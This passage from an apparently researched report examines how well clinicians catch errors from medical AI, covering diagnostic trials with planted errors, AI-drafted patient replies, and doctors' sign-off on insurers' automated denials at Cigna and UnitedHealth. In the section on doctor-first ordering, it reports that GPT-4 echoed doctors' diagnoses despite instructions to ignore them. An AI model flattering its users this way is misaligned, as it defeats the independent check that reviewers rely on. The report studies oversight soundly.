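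| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% of readings | Right answers turned wrong, as a share of all readings | 0.2% |

For the last two rows, the figure is the product of three others:

spoiled answers = share of wrong advice × share of those cases the doctor would get right alone × share of those in which the doctor gives way.

A better AI reduces the first of these, even if doctors are no better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose the AI in the mammogram experiment had been wrong only 2.3% of the time, as in the lung trial. A 60-point drop in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy on those cases would then have caused errors in about 1.4% of all their ratings. For very experienced radiologists, the figure would be about 0.8%.

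The rest of the difference comes partly from which cases real systems get wrong. In the lung trial, the AI tended to fail on cases that the pathologists also found hard. Of the 93 answers that matched the AI's mistake, 81 had already been wrong when the pathologist worked alone. Researchers who plant errors can put them in cases that doctors would normally get right, so each planted error can turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

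Telling the pathologists to be more careful would have done little for those 81 readings, because the pathologists didn't know the right answer. They needed a better test or a colleague who knew more. They were not especially resistant to the AI even when they had known the answer. At most 39 of the 120 answers had been right without AI, so the pathologists gave way in at least 31% of those cases (12 of 39).

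The task and the doctors' expertise also matter. All eight lung pathologists were board-certified. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, more than half of the participants had over 15 years' experience, and those with more experience relied less on the AI. Participants had to estimate a percentage, and on average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure. If the truth was 35%, an expert who moved from 40% to 60% made their estimate worse, but the change didn't count as automation bias because both estimates were above 25%.

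Time pressure had a similar hidden effect. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, they crossed to the wrong side of the threshold as often as before, 19 times in 280. But in those cases they ended up an average of 28 percentage points from the truth, instead of 19.

Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with AI. People who judge the same image twice often give different answers, especially near a threshold. In the lung trial, pathologists changed a right answer to a wrong one in 32 readings, and in 20 of these they weren't adopting an AI error. A group that judged every case twice without AI would show how many reversals to expect by chance, but neither study had such a group.

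### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical AI systems now cite sources, which should let a doctor check the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test of CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

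Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. As in the pathology studies, CORA made the mistakes itself.

When a doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions, or 65%. Doctors did so in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

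The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the sources, which are a good guide on the whole, and this is why a misleading one is so persuasive. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated them found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. Among doctors who had been wrong, a source that seemed supportive also raised the share who accepted a correct answer from 34% to 77%.

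The study doesn't prove that the sources caused the doctors to give way. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The groups of 23 and 25 decisions are also small.

Still, the result raises a problem for the FDA's exemption for clinical software, which depends on the doctor being able to review the basis of a recommendation, because a doctor can review the basis and become more confident in a wrong answer. Also showing the best evidence against the recommendation might give better results, but this study didn't test that.

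### Explanations, warnings and traffic lights

Explaining an AI system's reasoning is the most common proposal for reducing automation bias, but the evidence for it is poor. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations written by a language model made doctors agree with its diagnoses more often, even though they contained errors.

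Trying to change doctors' attitudes to AI hasn't clearly worked either. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, researchers gave four groups of radiologists different messages about AI before they started. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

Signals about each recommendation look more promising. The Lahore group tested them in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in the advice for three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number with a red, amber or green light.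 The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

Qazi and colleagues found that doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the first trial. The comparison is rough, because the trials used different doctors and ChatGPT versions and the true gain could be quite small. The same doctors saw both cues, so the trial can't show which one helped. The rating seems more likely to have helped, because doctors can't tell from a general accuracy figure which three of the six recommendations to distrust.

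The cues may work less well on natural errors, because other language models can probably spot an error inserted by hand more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose doctors catch 40% of wrong recommendations without cues. With cues, the three models flag 70 of every 100 wrong recommendations, and doctors catch 60% of those. The other 30 get a green light, and doctors catch only 20% of them. The total caught rises from 40 to 48, so the cues are worth having. But doctors now catch only half as many of the mistakes that all the models share, the ones for which a human reviewer is most useful.

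If the ratings are good enough to guide a doctor, a hospital could also have the software withhold poorly rated recommendations or ask for a second opinion, instead of showing the doctor a wrong answer next to a warning. However, the software would sometimes hold back good advice too.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Doctors might be harder to mislead if they write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In one group, the doctors read the AI's opinion before forming their own. In the other, they answered first, then gave the AI the case along with their answers. In both groups, the AI could produce a summary that compared the doctor's opinion with its own and criticised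 each diagnosis.

Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for patients, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

The result may have come about because the AI tended to agree with the doctors when they went first, so it isn't clear evidence against having doctors commit themselves first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it was given the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it wasn't. The AI tended to agree even though the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's answers.

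Designers can easily avoid this by having the AI write its opinion before it sees the doctor's, and showing the AI's opinion only after the doctor has answered. Everett and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, so it's unclear from their trial whether the order of human judgement matters once both opinions are independent.

The trial also had no planted errors, and a higher average score doesn't show that doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. If the AI answers first, doctors might get 85 of those 90 right but only 2 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong, or 87 in total. If the doctors answer first, they might get 79 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, or 84 in total. A hospital might accept the higher average and fewer caught mistakes of the AI-first order for minor complaints, but not for cases in which the AI's worst mistakes could kill someone.

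There were some signs of harm. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the doctors saw it, though they rose in 52. One participant noticed that the AI had reported a fever in a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold. The AI agreed at once when the doctor pointed this out. Everett and colleagues didn't report how many other participants missed such errors.

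### Where the AI did better alone

In several of these trials, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. The clearest example is an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Access made almost no difference to their scores, but GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

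| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87% |
| Guo and colleagues | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |

The first two rows show scores for diagnostic reasoning, and the last two show shares of correct answers. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI and the doctors using it. For CORA and the lung system, the figures for the AI alone come from how often each system was right. CORA's figure covers only the 192 questions that three doctors rated, so the comparison is approximate.

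In the lung trial, the pathologists made more errors by rejecting good AI advice than by accepting bad advice. About 350 of their wrong final answers came in readings where the AI had been right. Only 93 repeated an AI mistake, and most of those would have been wrong anyway. Making these pathologists more sceptical of the AI could easily have lowered their accuracy.

Nobody has established why doctors reject so much good advice. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have prompted GPT-4 poorly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted those impressions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. Better design helps, since Everett and colleagues closed most of the gap on the same cases by using a system built for collaboration.

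Written cases also make the AI look better than it is, because someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and chosen which findings to include. In a clinic, doctors have to do that work themselves, and a system that reasons well from a well-prepared summary may do worse when the summary leaves something out.

Reviewers may also lose skill as they come to rely on AI. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced software to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When experienced doctors worked without the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients or the season may have differed, and three months is too short to show lasting damage. But if the decline is real, a hospital that tests its reviewers only once, before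 they start using the system, will overestimate how many errors they catch later.

AI has improved detection in large trials of a different kind of task. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when doctors can easily check its output, such as a marked spot on an image that a radiologist can look at again. To check a proposed diagnosis, a doctor has to repeat most of the reasoning, and may be no better at it than the AI. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why a doctor with a single case and plenty of time can fail to catch a mistake.

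## AI-drafted replies to patients

Many American hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, but a draft reaches the patient only if a clinician sends it. Doctors answering messages have far less time per case than doctors had in most trials that gave them wrong diagnostic advice. In an experiment with planted errors, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Checking more carefully would use up much of the time the drafts are meant to save.

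### From the inbox to the send button

Patients send these messages through a hospital's online portal. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, report that the number of messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that a primary care doctor handles about 150 inbox messages a day, which takes an hour and a half and often extends past clinic hours. Hospitals hoped that AI drafts would save time and reduce burnout.

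*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked at Stanford. Epic, which supplies the hospital's records software, sorted each message by type, then gave GPT-4 the message, the last clinic note and a few facts such as the patient's age and allergies. The clinician saw the draft with the patient's message and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply". As with g-AMIE, the patient got no reply if the clinician did nothing. Unlike g-AMIE, GPT-4 had not interviewed the patient and had to work from what the patient chose to write.

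At the University of California San Diego, the AI-drafted reply ended with a line stating that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft that already contains this line before any doctor has worked on it. Patients can learn from the line that AI was involved, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked the reply.

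### Four planted errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area checked such drafts. Each doctor reviewed and edited 18 drafts, then sent them to fictitious patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

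PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis draft. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits, and all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

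Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix the error in each faulty draft, while seven to nine sent the draft unchanged. So between four and eight doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted every edited message as checked would overestimate how well its doctors were checking.

The two missed emergencies were probably harder to notice than a misspelled medicine. Advice about a stomach virus can be accurate and still be the wrong reply, and a doctor will notice this only by reconsidering the child's symptoms. Doctors have less reason to do that when the draft looks sensible.

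Nineteen of the 20 doctors still called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 said they reduced mental workload and 15 believed they were safe to use. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a faulty one. Doctors who don't notice an error have no reason to lower their rating, so a hospital can't rely on satisfaction surveys to check whether its drafts are safe.

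Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Fatigue and a tendency to see what they expected may also have contributed. But every doctor was given drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one. The doctors also knew that no real child would come to harm. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was faulty, and doctors may check even less carefully when errors are rarer.

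### Errors in the drafts that clinicians use

The best-known estimate of how often drafts are dangerous comes from a 2024 study by Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Its researchers judged 7% of GPT-4's drafts unsafe if left unedited and 58% acceptable as written. The study used 100 hypothetical messages with simulated records of cancer patients, according to Hu and colleagues' review. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to current models.

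Clinicians discard most drafts, which removes some of the unsafe ones before any editing begins. Suppose 70 of 1,000 drafts are unsafe and clinicians miss two-thirds of the errors. About 47 unsafe replies would go out if they used every draft, compared with about nine if they used a random 20%.

In practice, clinicians do better than chance at choosing which drafts to use. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automatic error checker on 1,570 Stanford drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. Low use of the drafts therefore partly reflects clinicians rejecting bad ones.

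The errors that remained in used drafts were more often subtle. A smaller share were wrong names or other patients' data, and a slightly larger share were failures to send a patient for urgent care. This evidence is weak because the used drafts contained only 36 errors and the checker often disagreed with a doctor who reviewed some of the same messages. But it fits Biro and colleagues' result, in which three-quarters of the doctors let the ketoacidosis draft through.

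### Little time saved

Stanford's five-week pilot in 2023 covered 162 clinicians, who used an average of 20% of the available drafts. Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in the time clinicians spent on replies. But clinicians reported less mental load, with the average score falling from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and less work exhaustion. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from nothing, even if it takes as long. However, fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group.

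In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues compared doctors who had AI drafts with doctors who didn't. With drafts, doctors spent 22% more time reading before they replied and 6% less time replying, though the 6% drop could be due to chance. Before the drafts arrived, one group typically took 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to reply. For that group, the changes would add about six seconds of reading and save about four seconds of writing.

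*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) reported that drafts cut turnaround time by about 7% in a larger study at NYU Langone in New York. Clinicians may have used drafts mostly for messages that were quick to answer anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit.

Unused drafts also take time to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the NYU team's estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message. If the message takes 20 seconds to read, the draft adds 27. A clinician who reads five such drafts and uses one spends 135 seconds on them, so the one she uses would have to save more than two minutes of writing to make up for it. Few replies take that long to write, at least by the San Diego figures. Clinicians can avoid most of this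 extra reading time only by ignoring or skimming drafts.

Drafts also affect only part of the work of answering a message. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* notes that each extra message adds more than two minutes of work in the records system, including searching for information, placing orders and documenting the case. Doctors still have to do these things, and may have to look up more information to check a draft they didn't write.

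### Drafts that should have been questions

Dartmouth College researchers Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much clinicians would have to edit AI-drafted replies in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They collected 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from one hospital system, used about 144,000 to train models, and drew test cases from the rest. For each test case, they compared a model's draft with a reply a clinician had written and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

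The best models reduced the expected editing by only 25–26%, about as much as using another clinician's reply as the draft (24%). Much of the remaining editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and a clinician in a hurry might accept a colleague's wording unchanged.

A more serious problem was that the models produced answers where clinicians would have asked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while 2% of drafts from models without special training or instructions included such questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft included a note that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant, and had to start the reply again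 because editing the AI's sentence would not have led to that question. When models were trained on examples built around what clinicians' replies usually contain, 29% of their drafts included questions about symptoms.

The Dartmouth researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting drafts than writing replies themselves, but they hadn't timed anyone, and no clinician had used the drafts on live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guessed that a draft starts to slow a doctor down when about 75% of it has to be changed, and helps substantially only when less than 30% does. Doctors he works with say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

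### The saving comes from unedited drafts

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered common questions about cataract surgery in three ways. The surgeons wrote some answers themselves, edited GPT-4o's drafts for others, and told the model what to change for the rest. They produced 144 answers with each method, which other surgeons in the study then rated without knowing how they had been written.

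| | Writing | Editing a draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing a draft took doctors almost as long as writing an answer. Nearly all the time saved came from the 110 drafts they left unchanged, on which they spent an average of about 21 seconds each. That is long enough to read a 60-word answer once, but not to look anything up. If they had edited every draft at the speed they edited the others, they would have saved about two seconds per answer.

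Hospitals can't avoid this conflict by asking doctors to be more careful, because doctors who work out each answer before accepting a draft save only the typing. Doctors who approve drafts quickly save more time, but they are likely to miss errors such as the ones Biro and colleagues planted.

Still, raters judged the answers with AI drafts more accurate and complete, on average, than the ones doctors wrote alone, and less likely to cause harm. For routine questions like these, a lightly checked draft may be safer than a hurried doctor's two-line reply, even if the doctor occasionally misses an error in the draft that they would not have made themselves. The result may not apply to messages that could conceal an emergency.

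### How drafts change what doctors write

Drafts also make replies longer. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that replies were 18% longer, and the Indian surgeons' answers were almost four times as long with a draft as without one. Some of the extra length is useful detail, but surgeons in the Indian study worried that longer answers would confuse patients. When they edited a draft, they mostly deleted text.

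Changes in the medical advice matter more. One surgeon normally told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath or shower, but didn't correct a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another feared that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". In the Mass General Brigham study, too, replies became more alike when doctors had AI drafts.

Greater consistency can be good for patients, who may otherwise get different instructions from different surgeons. One surgeon pointed out that a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same date for a follow-up visit. But then the hospital should choose the advice and put it in the model's instructions, because otherwise the model's default can become hospital policy without anyone deciding on it.

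### Changes to the send screen

Letting doctors instruct the model to revise a draft, instead of editing it themselves, had mixed results. The screen highlighted each change, and raters judged the answers slightly less harmful than directly edited ones. But when doctors wanted changes, they needed an average of 2.6 instructions and took much longer than writing the answer themselves would have. Practice might reduce the delay, since the method was new to them.

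Hospitals have more often tried to improve the draft itself. At NYU, better instructions to the model helped raise use from 12% to 20%. Ohio State University had less success with an older model, GPT-3.5. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) reviewed 201 drafts produced after several rounds of improvement and found that 27% had weaknesses in communication and no strengths. Two of the six clinicians in the pilot had already withdrawn, and the other four voted against adopting the tool because checking drafts added to their mental work. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians expected drafts from two models managed by their own institution to need less editing than Epic's.

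Mandal and colleagues proposed generating drafts only when they are likely to help. The NYU system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. A hospital could also withhold drafts when a message mentions symptoms that might be urgent, so that the doctor reads it without a suggested answer. Software that screens for such messages would sometimes miss an emergency, but the doctor would then be no worse off than now.

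Another option is to show doctors a warning beside a draft that may contain errors. Chen and colleagues' error checker compares each draft with up to five replies that clinicians wrote to similar messages. In a test on 100 past messages, it found 59 of the 102 errors a doctor had identified. Without the earlier replies, it found 30. But it also reported 75 errors that the doctor had not. If more than half of the warnings are false, busy clinicians may learn to dismiss them. Chen and colleagues haven't tested the checker in live use.

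Seeing mistakes may make clinicians check more. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey about AI-drafted medical documents, clinicians said they verified about 70% of the material on average. Those who had encountered errors checked more, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. The survey can't show that the errors caused the extra checking, but a hospital could test this by planting faulty drafts in practice sessions and telling clinicians which ones they missed. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a test inbox, separate from live patient records, where a hospital could run such sessions.

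## Doctors' sign-off on automated insurance denials

An insurer can require doctors to sign every denial but organise the work so that they sign without checking. Critics have accused two of the largest American health insurers of doing this. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials in batches after software compared billing codes. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that its staff had to stay close to a computer's estimate of how long each patient needed care. Both companies say doctors make the decisions.

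American insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds, so these denials require a doctor's sign-off.

### How PxDx worked

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that would qualify each for payment. Software compared each bill with the list and sent mismatches to a medical director, a doctor employed to review claims. Former employees said these doctors rejected the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

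According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors signed off on more than 300,000 automated denials over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing each of those for five minutes would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

PxDx is a lookup table with no goals of its own, so using a non-agentic system did nothing to prevent this.

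Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and a doctor both looked at it. Cigna had therefore paid many cheap claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing all the extra denials would have cost about $3.6 million, so they were worth making only if doctors hardly reviewed them.

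A doctor who reads the file can still make a bad decision. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would almost certainly have needed a test to document one. An independent doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

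### Cigna's reply

Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it speeds up payment by automatically approving 94% of the claims it checks. The check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. A doctor's office can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for a claim that PxDx rejects. Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers.

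Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months. But the high approval rate doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the 6% that were denied. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Cigna's best point is that the wrongful denial of a cheap test is easier to correct than the wrongful denial of an operation. But someone still has to challenge the denial, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

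Cigna also insists that PxDx doesn't involve algorithms, and repeated this in court (Cigna, 2025). PxDx compares codes with a list, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though it isn't AI. Whether PxDx is called an algorithm doesn't affect whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

### The Cigna lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met this requirement. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes him rejecting the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

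The judge was ruling on Cigna's request to dismiss the case, so he had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true and did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims. Courthouse News reported that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California sided with Cigna on one factual question, finding no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial comes with a particular letter, which these patients never received, and they had no evidence to the contrary. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials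 Pose New Legal Threat*, patients often can't prove that an algorithm handled their claim.

By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), both sides proposed that the patients apply by 29 October to represent a wider class. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth dispute involves more serious care. The company's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients.

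The complaint alleges that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the estimate, and disciplined or fired those who deviated. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* traces the alleged target to internal documents reported by the health news site STAT. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend one stay only by shortening another.

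UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that its care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who decide each case individually and without relying on the tool. Coordinators use the tool's estimates to plan patients' discharge and help set dates for reviewing whether patients still need care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also denies the 1% target and the alleged discipline.

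Even on the company's account, the estimate could affect who loses coverage. Suppose a patient needs 25 days of care, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage. The risk of a wrong denial is 5% with one review before day 25 and about 14% with three. A low estimate that led coordinators to schedule earlier and more frequent reviews could therefore cause more wrong denials, even if the doctors never saw it. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

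No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients pursue two contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* required UnitedHealth to produce documents about the tool, the company's AI review board, and the pay, evaluation and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 patients. These records could show whether staff were free to disagree with the tool's estimates.

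The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but a stricter policy applied by attentive doctors could also have caused it.

As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class. In May, Elkins (2026) set a trial-ready date of December 2027 in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. But on 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others.

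### A different failure from automation bias

In the trials with planted errors, doctors had the case in front of them and were free to reject the AI's advice. An insurer's doctor may be perfectly able to spot a wrong denial but lack the time, the patient's file or the freedom to disagree. The catch rate depends on all of these:

catch rate = share of cases examined × share of errors spotted × share of those the reviewer can correct.

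Suppose doctors open one file in 100, spot 60% of the errors in those files, and correct every error they spot. They would correct 0.6% of all errors. Training them to spot 90% would raise that total to only 0.9%, while opening half the files at the original 60% would raise it to 30%. If fear of discipline then stopped doctors from correcting half of the errors they found, the total would fall to 15%.

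An insurer could find out why its doctors approve wrong denials by giving them a sample of past denials with complete files, enough time and no targets. If the doctors reverse many of the denials, the problem is probably their working conditions. If they still approve denials that independent specialists consider wrong, they need training or better information.

### Measuring whether sign-off is real

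Review time is the easiest measure to collect. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a figure that low is strong evidence against individual review. A longer time is weaker evidence that a doctor reviewed the file, because the doctor can leave it open without reading it. Averages can also mislead, because doctors who spend two minutes on one claim in 100 and no time on the rest also average 1.2 seconds. A record of which files the doctors opened would help to identify this pattern.

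The override rate is the share of the machine's proposals that reviewers reject. As in Utah's prescription trial, a rate near zero could reflect accurate software or careless doctors. Comparing doctors' override rates is more informative. If an insurer assigns claims at random, and one doctor overrides 8% while another overrides 0.1%, they are almost certainly applying different standards. ProPublica's figures cover only denials, so they don't give an override rate for PxDx.

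Reversals on appeal can reveal wrong denials that the original reviewer approved, but people often misread them. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responded to social media posts that presented an AI with a "90% error rate" as breaking news. The figure comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth, which alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies the reversal rate, and the 0.2% comes from a study of a different kind of insurance.

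If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, but the number of errors among the other 99,800 denials would still be unknown. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 90% too high for denials in general. But some of the people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal. Patients can also submit new evidence, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the information available.

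A House committee drew a more cautious conclusion from similar data in a letter to Cigna. According to ProPublica, the committee cited a reversal rate of about 80% for certain denials of advance approval, and said that if those figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx would be wrongly leaving patients with bills. PxDx reviews claims after treatment, so its reversal rate could be quite different.

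A better test would be for independent doctors to review a random sample of denials with the full files. If they would reverse 120 out of 1,000, about 12% of all denials are probably wrong, and that estimate doesn't depend on who appeals. Carefully reviewing 1,000 denials would cost an insurer far less than carefully reviewing every claim.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where people blame an accident on a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle an unfamiliar emergency. Blaming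 only the pilots' errors ignores how the automation contributed to them.

When a medical director signs a batch of denials, the doctor's name goes on the letters, but other people chose the list of acceptable diagnoses, designed the screen and decided how many doctors to hire. If a denial is wrong, the company can point to the doctor who signed it.

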